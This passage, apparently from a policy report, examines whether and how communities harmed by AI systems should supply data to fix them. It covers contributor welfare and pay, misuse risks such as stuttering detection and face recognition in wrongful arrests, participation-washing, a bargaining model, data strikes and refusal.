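Tattle took several precautions. Contributors could open the documents only during workshops, which meant nobody had to face the material alone. Those who did not want to write could contribute by talking. A mental health organisation offered counselling, and some contributors used it.

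Contributors still said the workshops had been hard on them, especially those on sex crimes. The timetable may have made this worse, because Tattle held the three workshops on hate a week apart but fitted the three on sex crimes into twelve days, which left people less time to recover from the more upsetting material. Tattle also told contributors about the counselling only at the end, too late to help anyone who had struggled after the first session.

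Even so, this was much better than the conditions GIZ describes for content moderators. In Indonesia, a wellness break either counts against a moderator's productivity or has to be made up with unpaid overtime. Non-disclosure agreements can stop moderators from telling even a therapist what they have seen.

How contributors are paid can also affect how much abuse they read. For the Uli dataset, Tattle paid labellers per post. They could skip any post and leave whenever they liked, and 16 of the original 20 stayed to the end. But if they weren't paid for skipped posts, they lost money by refusing to read upsetting ones. Hourly pay removes that pressure, though the contributors Chandhiramowuli interviewed had no strong preference for either method.

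Tattle's labellers each labelled roughly 2,000 tweets over five months. Together they covered nearly 8,000 tweets in each of three languages, with several people labelling some of the tweets. Most of the tweets Tattle had collected were harmless, so it used existing software to choose a sample with more abuse, which made each hour of labelling more useful but also more unpleasant.

Active learning can reduce how much contributors have to read, because a model helps choose the examples it would learn most from. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) used it in *ALTO* to build a dataset of abuse against women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Women working with civil society organisations in the regions labelled 3,022 of about 19,000 posts, after training in how to recognise trauma and limit its effects. For Swahili, a model fine-tuned on the new data caught 82% of the abusive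 posts, compared with 47% for the best existing system the researchers tested.

A small dataset was therefore enough to make a large difference, but it is less clear how much abuse the method spared the labellers. About 42% of the posts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were abusive, compared with 7% in the older datasets they tested, and they did not measure how many posts a random sample would have needed. Labellers also had to redo earlier posts when the researchers changed the guidelines. Tattle had avoided some of this with Uli by having four of its own team test the guidelines on small batches for three months. That moved part of the burden to staff, who also belonged to marginalised genders.

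### The work of finding contributors

Someone has to recruit contributors and convince them that a project is honest. World Wide Dishes, a food dataset for testing what AI systems know about different cultures, relied on volunteers. By the end of a month-long campaign in April 2024, it had 765 dishes from 106 countries, with more than 170 people involved. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of its "community ambassadors", who recruited people in their home regions and helped them take part.

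One ambassador got fewer entries than she had hoped from posting on social media, so she messaged people individually. Another thought people trusted her because she had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years. The project relied on the goodwill she had built over those years.

Ambassadors found that contributors could read the consent form in their own language but couldn't understand it, so the organisers wrote a shorter one. They held office hours to explain image licences, and one of them filled in the form for people in the Democratic Republic of Congo who couldn't get online. Contributors wanted to use WhatsApp instead of mailing lists, which brought the project into the organisers' personal accounts. Contributors also spent time, which nobody counted, ringing their parents and grandparents to ask how to make dishes.

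The project had no money to pay contributors. Some ambassadors were selective about whom they approached because they were in effect asking friends and family to work for free. Paying 170 people for one hour each at Tattle's basic rate would have cost about $2,300, which suggests that even a small grant could have eased the problem. But this account comes from the organisers' recollections, and contributors may have felt differently. Many may have enjoyed talking about food, though people are unlikely to enjoy talking about slurs.

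### Fees, partnerships and royalties

A fixed fee is the simplest alternative to hourly wages or prizes. AImpower, a non-profit founded by Shaomei Wu, offered English speakers who stutter £35 for a one-hour recorded video call, as a gift card or through PayPal. *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI*, a notice from the British stammering charity STAMMA, warns that contributors take part at their own risk and that researchers and developers will get the recordings. The fee is generous for an hour's work, but the speaker gets nothing more even if the recording proves useful to others for years.

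Tattle paid the four media organisations, rather than each contributor, for their work on the slur list and other joint work. Paying organisations is convenient when people contribute as part of their jobs, and it can support an organisation that will still exist when the list needs updating. Each contributor's compensation then depends on their employer.

Tattle has also considered royalties, which would give contributors a share of any money that platforms pay for the slur list. Royalties would reward contributors for the value of the data as well as their time. But they depend on someone being willing to pay, and they would be hard to collect on a dataset that anyone can use for free. Tattle would also have to decide how much each person's contribution was worth, which is difficult when one person's remark prompts another to write an entry.

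### Should contributors be paid at all?

Most of the contributors Chandhiramowuli interviewed were satisfied with their pay and said they had joined mainly because of the project's goals. An assistant professor described the money as "more like an extra for me, like a gift or a prize". If contributors care more about the purpose than the money, a project with a small budget might do better to involve more people than to pay a few well. High pay for reading abuse could also tempt people who badly need money into work that harms them.

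But the people who said they were satisfied had accepted ten times the industry rate. A past contributor who works as an author and technology policy consultant turned the project down because the pay was too low. The assistant professor also acknowledged that it was a privilege not to depend on the money. Some of the other contributors were freelancers or on short contracts, and they might lose income by spending an afternoon in a workshop.

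Unpaid projects tend to attract people who can afford to volunteer. This is unfair and makes the data worse, because poorer members of the group may face different kinds of abuse or find it harder to escape. Pay can tempt people into harmful work, but limiting their exposure and letting them stop without losing pay would address that risk better than paying them less.

### Is it a second burden?

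People who favour refusing to supply data object that supplying it leaves the repair to those who were harmed. Hall and colleagues cite earlier research that calls producing data about one's own life an "epistemic burden", and they criticise telling communities to "participate or be excluded".

Tattle's workshops did burden contributors, but nobody knows how much, because nobody measured their wellbeing before and after. Many already dealt with similar material in their jobs, and nine more hours may have added little or may have been hard to bear on top of that. Most had worked with Tattle before, which suggests they had found the earlier work tolerable, but people who had found it intolerable would have been unlikely to return.

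Software that filters abuse needs examples, and if affected people don't read them, a data worker will probably have to, for a few dollars an hour and with little or no proper counselling. According to one expert GIZ consulted, most content moderators are women, so many of them would be reading abuse aimed at people like themselves. The case for asking affected people is stronger when the work needs knowledge that only they have.

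The objection is also stronger when the company responsible pays nothing. Both Uli and ALTO include posts from Twitter, now X, which neither project lists as a funder. Uli was funded by a research award and the Mozilla Foundation, while ALTO's funders included Sweden's aid agency and the United Nations Population Fund. MLCommons is a partial exception, because the AI industry helps to support it. A charity or an aid agency can pay contributors well for their time, but then someone other than the company is still paying for the repair.

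Sometimes the affected group's own organisations bear the burden. Meta's Trusted Partner programme asks expert organisations around the world to report content that threatens people at risk. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe a review in which some partners found that the programme had too few resources and that they carried much of the work and risk of reporting, with no commitment from Meta to put things right.

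## Can the data be used against the people who gave it?

A recording of someone stuttering can help software understand people who stutter, but it can also help software detect that a speaker stutters, which an employer or insurer might want to know. Contributors take this risk in addition to the time they spend and the distress the work can cause. Their recordings also expose other people who stutter to the risk, because a detector works on people who never contributed.

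### From transcribing a stutter to detecting one

Gong and colleagues used the stuttering marks in AS-70, the Mandarin dataset, to train both speech recognisers and stuttering detectors. They removed the marked repetitions from the transcripts before training the recognisers, and cut the recordings into short clips to train the detectors.

The best detector had an F1 score of 0.84 for fillers, 0.78 for repeated words and 0.43 for blocks, which are often silent. Random guessing would have scored 0.17, 0.32 and 0.08. Gong and colleagues had a good reason to want a detector, because mainland China has few speech therapists and automatic diagnosis could help families who can't get a timely one.

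An employer could run the same kind of detector on recorded job interviews. This misuse is hypothetical, but the detector's modest scores on single clips wouldn't do much to prevent it, because half an hour of conversation contains about 300 clips of the length in AS-70. If the detector flagged 40% of the clips from someone who stutters and 10% of those from a fluent speaker, it would flag about 120 clips for the first and 30 for the second, and the employer could easily tell them apart.

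The employer would still make a lot of mistakes, because only about 1% of people stutter. Suppose the detector flags 95% of applicants who stutter and 2% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 applicants, it would flag 95 who stutter and 198 who don't, many of whom might just be nervous.

Publishing AS-70 without its stuttering marks wouldn't remove the risk. Everyone recorded for it stutters, so a developer could still train a detector to distinguish those voices from any collection of fluent Mandarin. The same problem applies to any dataset drawn from a single group, because being included labels a person as a member.

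However, withholding AS-70 would do little to stop anyone from building a stuttering detector for English, because Sep-28k, the collection of podcast clips, has labels for stuttering. It has no transcripts, so it suits detection better than transcription. Poor speech recognition can also lead to discrimination without a detector. If an automated interview garbles the answers of an applicant who stutters, the applicant may lose the job even though nobody meant to screen for stuttering.

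Li and colleagues asked people who stutter how much they worried about someone using their data to develop discriminatory technology. The average was 3.83 out of 5 in China and 3.44 in the United States. Respondents in both countries were slightly more worried about harmful AI-generated content, with averages of 3.95 and 3.65.

### The dispute over face recognition

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's, and a police search compares one face with a whole database. Both rely on the same ability to tell faces apart, so photographs that help a phone recognise a dark-skinned owner could also help the police find that person in a crowd.

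Many people first heard about the problem in 2018, when the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested how well systems from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii guessed the gender of people with different skin tones. IBM responded by promising a service almost ten times as accurate on darker-skinned women, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study reveals racial bias in facial recognition software*.

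Identifying the wrong person is much more serious than guessing the wrong gender. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* describes a woman named Williams who spent six months in jail after a bank investigator's search returned her name. Nobody had checked whether she could have been at the scene. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026, while Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls one man's case the fifteenth. Most of the people wrongly arrested were Black.

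The case for better data is that the police already have this technology and its mistakes harm innocent people. A Black man gains nothing when software confuses him with another Black man. Campaigning for a ban may take years, and in the meantime a more accurate system would put fewer innocent people under suspicion. It also seems possible to close the accuracy gap between groups, since Biometric Update reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences in the latest US government tests.

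*Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) argued for refusing to be included. Hassein, a software developer and organiser in New York, sympathised with efforts to remove bias from software but asked who would benefit from systems that could reliably identify Black people. Half of American adults were already in a police face recognition database. Police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death, and a more accurate system would have been worse for those people. Hassein suggested demanding that the police stop using the technology, and finding ways to fool it in the meantime.

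In *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, Samudzi (2019) asked why Black people would fight to be more legible to a system designed to police them. Malkia Devich Cyril, founder of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, said in Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* that nobody should aim to make the technology easier to use against people of colour. More recent events support their worry. According to AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*, police in New Orleans reportedly made dozens of arrests using live alerts from a private camera network, despite a 2022 city ordinance that restricted face recognition to investigations of specific past incidents.

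The two sides mostly worry about different errors. One is failing to match someone the police are looking for, which lets that person escape notice. Hassein hoped for this advantage but admitted it would be temporary. The other error is matching the wrong person, which may send an innocent person to jail. Software that is bad at telling Black faces apart can make both errors, so it may protect one Black person while putting another at risk of jail.

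But better accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful arrests, because the number of wrong matches also depends on how often the police search. If a developer halves the error rate and the police then run three times as many searches, wrong matches rise by half. Detroit tightened its rules after three wrongful arrests and a 2024 settlement, and searches there have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). If the remaining searches go wrong as often as before, that prevents as many wrong matches as cutting the software's error rate by 91%. The police lose correct matches too, though presumably they gave up the least useful searches first.

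How police use a match also matters. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes at least seven arrests in which officers put the software's match in a photo line-up. The witness then picked the person who looked most like the suspect, but that resemblance was why the software had produced the match in the first place. A better algorithm might even make this mistake more likely when the culprit isn't in the database, because it would find a more convincing lookalike.

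Equal accuracy wouldn't have been enough to protect the man in Biometric Update's fifteenth case, who is white. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that the police relied on the match even though he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who, he says, arrested him on a match alone, although the police department's policy treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI.

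Wrongful arrests are therefore a fairly weak reason to ask Black people for more photographs. The best algorithms already show small accuracy gaps between racial groups in tests, and police work caused most of the failures in these cases. The case for better data is stronger for products people choose to use, such as phones that unlock by face. Refusing to contribute is a weak defence against the police, who can search driving licence photographs without asking anyone. Limits on police searches, if enforced, would protect people better than either contributing photographs or refusing to.

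### Five dollars for a face

The demand for diverse faces has led to its own abuses. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that Randstad, a staffing agency working for Google, had sent contractors to several American cities to scan Black people's faces. Former workers said they had orders to look for homeless people in Atlanta, who were less likely to talk to the media, and for people in California who would be attracted by a $5 gift card. They also said managers told them to rush people through the consent forms and to say the phone wasn't recording, according to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019). Some workers told people the scan was a "selfie game", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019).

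Google said it wanted its phones' face unlock to work for every skin tone, the kind of repair that critics of biased software had asked for. It also said it had told contractors to be truthful. It called the reported tactics "very disturbing" and suspended the research. One former worker said no Google manager had been present for the order about homeless people. But a company that pays an agency to find many dark-skinned faces quickly gives that agency a reason to look for people who are cheap to recruit and unlikely to complain.

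Many other developers used people's data without asking them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 datasets that researchers had used to test image software for bias. Most were built from images scraped from the internet. The creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them.

### What consent cost Sony

Xiang and colleagues at Sony's AI division built an alternative called FHIBE. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all submitted with a signed consent form. The median pay for people in the photographs was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

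Sony paid about $308,500 to collect 28,703 images and about $450,000 more for checking, legal services and a data platform. It discarded nearly two-thirds of the images, many because of problems with consent or copyright forms. The total comes to about $74 for each published image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. A company might accept this cost for a test set, but a training set of a million images would cost $74 million at the same price.

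FHIBE is for testing software, and users may not train on it except to develop methods for finding or reducing bias. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) also prohibits users from trying to identify anyone, inferring sensitive traits such as ethnicity, or using the dataset to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. These terms are in tension with the argument about wrongful arrests, because nobody may use FHIBE to check whether a police tool confuses Black people with one another. The terms also can't stop a company from using FHIBE to improve a general face recognition model and later selling that model to the police.

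Sony recruited nobody living in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. The datasheet doesn't explain why, but all four states have laws that cover biometric data, so legal risk is a likely reason. If so, Sony left out some of the Americans with the best legal protection.

Good pay also attracted fraud. The suppliers Sony hired paid more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people, which gave impostors a reason to submit strangers' photographs. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched online by hand for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found 14 and removed those too. At that rate, searching for the other 1,617 would have found about 57 more. Some of them may have posted their own pictures, but a few people may be in this consent-based dataset without having consented.

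### Recording queer voices

For some groups, being identified is more dangerous than being misunderstood. In 2026, Sheppard and colleagues at the University of Calgary and Meta proposed a framework for collecting queer people's speech. They worry about "gaydar" systems, which supposedly detect that someone is queer. Even a very inaccurate system could do harm, because an official who believes it will treat everyone it flags as queer.

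Even a label as ordinary as gender, which speech datasets routinely record, can expose someone. "Male" or "female" reveals little about most speakers, but "non-binary" outs the speaker. Without the label, it is hard to tell whether speech recognisers work less well for non-binary people, and the existing evidence is limited. One study compared speech models on speakers listed as male, female and "other" in a public dataset. None of the models worked best for the "other" group, but that group had only 8 to 86 speakers, depending on the language.

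The framework has four overlapping stages. Members of the community first decide whom the project serves and whom it leaves out. They then agree on what to record, how to store it and whether to publish it. Next, they decide how people can take part, for example by recording, annotating or organising. Finally, each person decides how to be credited, who may use their recordings and whether to withdraw them. Later stages can reopen earlier ones. For example, the project may need to reconsider publishing if being identified as queer would endanger some speakers.

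Sheppard and colleagues don't say whether such a dataset should be public. Publication might help some people feel "out and proud", but it might also help others target them. They also leave open which decisions need the whole group's agreement, which is probably the hardest question. A speaker who is happy to be out can consent for herself, but her recording could help train a detector that someone uses on a person who isn't out. The framework is a list of good questions that nobody has yet used to build a dataset.

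### Which protections work?

The AS-70 team deleted names, addresses, birth dates and workplaces from the transcripts and muted them in the audio. This is slow work, and Li and colleagues doubt that it hides speakers well, because a voice is distinctive and a stutter makes it more so. A coworker might still recognise the speaker. Disguising the voice could help, but it might also distort the strained sounds and pauses that make the recording useful.

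Faces are no easier to hide. Blurring a face can leave a tattoo or birthmark visible, and a blurred face is useless for testing face recognition. Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders and replaced exact locations with the name of a city, but Hutiri and Hoag say it can't guarantee anonymity. Even perfect anonymity would protect only the contributors, because a stuttering detector trained on anonymous recordings could still be used against other people who stutter.

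Limiting access can prevent misuse as well as exposure. A professor who helps run a database of disfluent speech told Li and colleagues that she had turned down someone who wanted the recordings for an art installation, because contributors hadn't given them for that. Sheppard and colleagues point to Databrary, a library of research videos of children, which admits only researchers who have had ethics training and whose institution answers to an ethics board. Such checks keep out careless users and people who admit to a bad purpose, but they are less effective against someone who lies on the form. Copies are also hard to recall, and Xiang and colleagues note that withdrawn datasets still circulate in altered versions. Sony keeps a list of who downloads FHIBE, so it can tell them to delete a withdrawn image, but it doesn't track what they do with the data.

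Releasing data under evaluation-only terms reduces the risk only if developers keep to those terms, because nothing technical stops them from training on files they have downloaded. It is safer to keep the recordings and have developers submit their models for testing, as competitions with hidden test sets do. But testing alone doesn't improve a model, so a developer whose model does badly may come back and ask for training data.

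A detailed test can point to a repair that needs no more data from the harmed group. Xiang and colleagues found that face verification software was less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and traced this to their greater variety of hairstyles. They suggest that a developer could make the software more accurate across hairstyles instead of photographing more people from a group that may already feel watched.

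A group can also decline to build the dataset, which makes most sense when misuse would depend on that particular data and the benefit is small or uncertain. The case for declining is stronger for queer speech than for stuttered speech, because the evidence that recognisers fail queer speakers is still weak and nobody can undo being outed. For people who stutter, the benefit is large and well measured, and others can already build stuttering detectors from podcasts. An unsure group could start with a private test set and decide about training data once it knows how badly the system fails.

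## Does helping weaken a group's power to demand more?

A group that hands over its data gives up something the developer wanted, and may then find it harder to win anything else. Its cooperation can also make the developer look better than it deserves. Waymo refused the Austin school district's request for a pause, but after the district lent it buses for half a day, Waymo could describe the two as collaborating. The district kept recording violations, though, and two federal agencies kept investigating, so helping doesn't seem to have silenced anyone in this case.

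### Co-optation

Co-optation happens when a powerful organisation gives its critics a role without real power, which makes the organisation look legitimate and weakens their criticism. Birhane and colleagues give an example from the 1920s, when British officials in Africa ruled through local chiefs and presented the arrangement as participation. They also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit".

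Participation in technology design involved more bargaining when it began. In Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers helped trade unions negotiate over the new technology that employers wanted to introduce. In the same period, large American companies used participatory design to make better office products at lower cost, and the people who helped were unlikely to gain any power from it.

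In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers about participation-washing, which had already occurred in international development and urban planning. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes labelling images and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often without knowing that this improves a model. In consultation, designers hold a workshop or two and then carry on alone. In participation as justice, the people affected share control through a long partnership. Sloane and colleagues doubt that such a partnership can survive in a company that wants to sell one product everywhere.

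Birhane and colleagues sort projects by purpose. Some aim to improve a model's performance, some to improve a design process, and a few let a community explore what it wants, including whether it wants the system at all. Most requests for recordings or labels aim to improve performance. The developer sets the tasks in advance, the contributors may never see the whole system, and nothing guarantees that they will benefit. Contributors to Tattle's workshops had more influence, because they changed what counted as a sex-related crime, but they had no say over what chatbot developers would do with the test.

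A company that openly buys an hour of someone's speech at a fair price and claims nothing more isn't participation-washing. It would be if the company later told regulators that people who stutter had helped to design the product. An honest purchase can still reduce the seller's bargaining power, but that is a separate problem.

### How companies use participation

*Going public* (Groves, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with nine people who worked on participation in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. They described participation as rare and improvised. The most common form was a quick consultation, usually late in development and sometimes with specialists in law, education or health instead of the public. One employee said the company's outside experts signed non-disclosure agreements and their work became the company's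 intellectual property. An affected group that signed such an agreement would lose power directly, because its members might not be free to tell a journalist that the fix had failed.

Another employee described companies that harm a community and then rush to ask for its help, and imagined the community's reply: "you made this product, and now you need help fixing it!" One of the outside experts had been in meetings where the people in charge treated the expert's mere presence as approval.

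Twelve interviews from 2022 and early 2023 can't show how common any of this is. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. While 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or how easy they were to use, usually after the developer had decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with the people it would affect. Most of the respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so the percentages are rough, but the gaps are large.

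In the 131 projects collected in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. This seems to contradict the previous point, but Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. The collection is therefore a better guide to what serious participation looks like than to how often it happens.

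Even serious projects find it hard to conclude that nobody should build the system. Bondre, in an essay published by the Technical University of Munich, points out that funding, timetables and careers depend on delivering one. In a Danish project on job placement, data scientists assumed they would build software to profile individuals, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how their organisation worked. Similarly, once a group that supplies data has helped to treat the problem as a shortage of examples, it may struggle to get others to consider another cause, such as a badly trained remote assistant.

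### Why leverage disappears

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of leverage to the public as a whole, which has some power over technology companies because their products depend on people's data. But data is hard to bargain with.

One reason helping may weaken a group's bargaining power is that data costs almost nothing to copy. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that competition therefore pushes the price of information towards zero. Buyers also can't judge information properly until they have seen it, and by then they may no longer need to pay for it. A group that publishes its data can no longer limit who has it. Birhane and colleagues see this risk in Masakhane's translation work, because companies with more computing power could use the openly shared data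 to improve their own products and even become the accepted authorities on African languages.

Contributors also can't easily take data back. A developer can delete a recording but keep the model trained on it, and removing what the model learned from the recording would normally require training it again without that recording. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photographs and the face recognition models it had trained on them, but few groups of volunteers could force a company to do that.

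The developer also usually gets the data before anyone knows whether the fix works. Contributors could hand over their recordings in instalments and wait for results, but this gives them limited protection. The first recordings improve the system most, so the developer may already have most of what it wanted by the time it disappoints the group. In the invented example of a speech recogniser, increasing the stuttered speech from one hour to 16 hours gave about three-quarters of the improvement gained by increasing it to 1,024 hours.

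Contributors keep more leverage when their data goes out of date. People who post abuse keep inventing slurs and coded phrases, so Chandhiramowuli and colleagues note that a list like Tattle's needs regular updates. A platform that came to rely on the list would have to keep going back to its contributors for them. Recordings of stuttering don't go out of date in the same way, so the people who supply them have less of this leverage.

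### A bargaining example

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how a group's need for a fix affects what it can ask for. Suppose the developer would gain $F$ from the group's data. The fix is worth $G$ to the group, and supplying the data costs the group $c$. If the developer pays the group $p$, the developer ends up ahead by $F - p$ and the group by $G - c + p$. If they split the total gain equally, these two amounts are the same, and so

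$$p = \frac{F - G + c}{2}$$

Instead of money, the developer could offer the group a deadline, a say in the design, or any other concession from which the group gains as much as the developer loses.

In the table, the fix is always worth 60 to the group and supplying the data always costs it 10.

| Situation | What a deal is worth to the developer | Payment to the group | Each side's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
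| The developer badly wants the data | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| The developer has little use for the data | 20 | −15 | 35 |
| The developer has little use for the data, but failing to agree would cost it a further 60 | 80 | 15 | 65 |

In the second case the group receives nothing and would even pay 15 to get the fix. Groups rarely give money to technology companies, but they can contribute unpaid work instead, such as transcribing their own recordings.

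The formula subtracts $G$, so the more a group needs the fix, the less it can charge for helping. Groups also tend to be badly served because developers expect to gain little from serving them, so $F$ is small too. Outside pressure can change this. In the last row, a regulator would impose an order costing the developer 60 unless it reached an agreement, and the group would go from paying 15 to receiving 15, even though its data would be no more useful.

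Whether the equal split is fair depends on where the bargaining starts. The example starts with the group left harmed, so it counts the fix as a benefit to the group. Someone who thinks the developer owes the group the fix would reject that starting point. If the law guaranteed the fix with or without a deal, $G$ would drop out of the formula and the group's need would no longer weaken its bargaining position.

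Some evidence suggests that companies respond to pressure. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". In their survey, 28% gave legal requirements as a reason for involving people, while 11% wanted to give some control to those affected. Waymo announced its recall less than two weeks after the federal regulator asked whether it planned one. The question may not have caused the recall, but the regulator had powers over Waymo that the district lacked. Companies face less legal pressure to involve affected people. Bondre notes that even the European Union's AI Act doesn't explicitly require their involvement in risk management or in assessments of a system's effect on people's rights.

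### Data strikes

In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data to make a company's product worse and pressure the company to meet their demands. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They removed the strikers' data, trained the system on the rest, and counted how many good recommendations it still made. A moderately sized strike reduced accuracy to that of the best methods of 1999.

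That is a large effect, but the simulation assumes that the company retrains without the strikers' data, and it can't show whether the company would then make concessions. The strikers also lost their own personalised recommendations. An affected group would be in a much worse position than these film fans. If people who stutter went on strike, speech recognition would stay bad for them and hardly change for anyone else, so most of the developer's customers wouldn't notice.

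Real strikes by users have had mixed results at best. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) describes a 2009 strike over the terms of service of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and a 2015 revolt on Reddit over a dismissed employee. It also lists demands made of Facebook, including monthly audits and raising the minimum age from 13 to 16. As the title suggests, the author doubts that such strikes work in their current form. Separate campaigns can also interfere with each other. In the recommender systems studied in *algorithmic collective action with two collectives*, a second group's actions could reduce the first group's effect by up to 75%.

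Giving data to a competitor is a more promising tactic for a small group than withholding it. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) calls this conscious data contribution. A large company with plenty of data loses little when a few people withhold theirs, but a small company with little data can improve a lot when it receives the same amount. People who stutter could help a rival build a speech recogniser that understands them, which would give them a working product and put pressure on the company that failed them. The rival might still lose for other reasons, such as a lack of money or customers who don't bother to switch.

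### Collective bargaining

Workers deal with a similar imbalance by bargaining together. Vincent and colleagues (2025) propose that people who produce information form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reports on how the companies use the data. Competition law could get in the way, because sellers who agree on terms together may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments to make clear that such groups are allowed. The proposal has had little testing so far.

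The best evidence that collective pressure can work comes from trade unions. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues point to the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which actors and screenwriters used their power as workers to limit how studios used AI. Phillips reports in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* that in October 2026, unions of actors, writers and musicians asked a federal judge in a case against OpenAI to reject the argument that training on other people's work is fair use. Workers who label data and moderate content are organising too. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* on a new initiative to link their efforts across countries.

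An affected group would find it harder to copy the Hollywood strikes. The actors and writers could withhold their future work as well as their data, and studios can't make many films without them. People who stutter have no common employer, and most have never met. If an association of them refused to make recordings, a developer could still recruit seventy other people who stutter.

The group may also be negotiating with the wrong organisation. Pearce (2026) argues in *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common* that media unions now face employers that are losing out to much richer technology companies. Contributors often deal with a charity or a university that has no control over the companies using their data. Tattle's contributors could have won every concession they wanted from Tattle without changing anything at Instagram.

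Better estimates of what each dataset is worth would help in negotiations, but *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they wouldn't remove the imbalance of power. Some companies rewrite their terms of service so that users have to agree to have their data used for training.

### Refusal

A striker wants something in return for coming back, but someone who refuses may never intend to take part. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues discuss "informed refusal", the scholar Ruha Benjamin's term for the counterpart of informed consent, which holds that people should be able to understand what a project's organizers want from them and say no. Birhane and colleagues go further and count refusal as a form of participation, because it can also shape what happens.

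A group loses least by refusing when it can use its data in another way. The Māori speakers, for example, could still build their own language tools. A licence that preserves control can let a group share its data and keep that option. In the bargaining example, a group that can make its own fix gains less from the developer's fix, so $G$ falls and the group can ask for more.

*Data Leverage* cites a survey in which 30% of respondents had stopped or changed their use of a technology to protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so. But people would find it much harder to give up the prospect of software that understands their speech than to give up a website they can live without.

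### The case for giving the data anyway

Withholding data hurts the group's own members first, possibly including some who had no part in the decision. An association's leaders might be able to wait two years for better terms, while another member loses a job because an automated telephone system can't understand him. The longer a group holds out, the better the terms have to be to make up for the harm to its members.

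Developers may also find other sources of data, including artificial speech made from recordings a group has already published. Suppose, in the first row of the bargaining table, that other data would bring the developer 70 of its 100 and the group 42 of its 60, with no work by the group. The group's own data would then add only 30 for the developer and 18 for the group, and the payment would fall from 25 to 11. But the group would still gain 42 if the talks failed, so it would have less reason to worry about losing the deal.

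When a group refuses to help, the data developers use instead can also be bad. If Tattle's contributors had refused, chatbot developers might have tested their products with the Hindi prompts translated from American English and reported that the products had passed.

Most of the Tattle contributors whom Chandhiramowuli interviewed leaned towards giving the data to Instagram, X and YouTube, even for free, over withholding it to make those companies answer for their neglect. They mostly left the decision to Tattle, however. One contributor saw no real conflict if the data "even marginally benefits women, queer people, trans people" and others the project wanted to support.

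There were few interviews, and people who objected strongly to helping the platforms may never have joined. One exception was a woman who had previously been involved as a researcher. When she came back as a contributor to the Hindi test, she questioned its licensing terms and argued for more independence and control over the dataset. Tattle valued her criticism.

The majority's view makes sense if the platforms have little to gain from the data. The contributor who said the platforms would already have acted if they wanted to was in effect saying that $F$ is small, so holding out for money is unlikely to produce any. But a platform that is given the data doesn't have to use it, and the group gets its 60 only if the developer makes the fix. A commitment to use the data by a certain date and publish the results might therefore be worth more to contributors than a fee, and cost the platform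 less.

The Austin district probably gave up little bargaining power by lending its buses. Waymo could have found school buses and a car park elsewhere, so refusing would hardly have forced it to accept the pause. The district's camera footage gave it much more leverage, because it showed the public and the regulators what the cars were doing. A group usually has less to bargain with after sharing a recording that can repair a system, but sharing proof of harm can increase the pressure on the developer, however many people have a copy.
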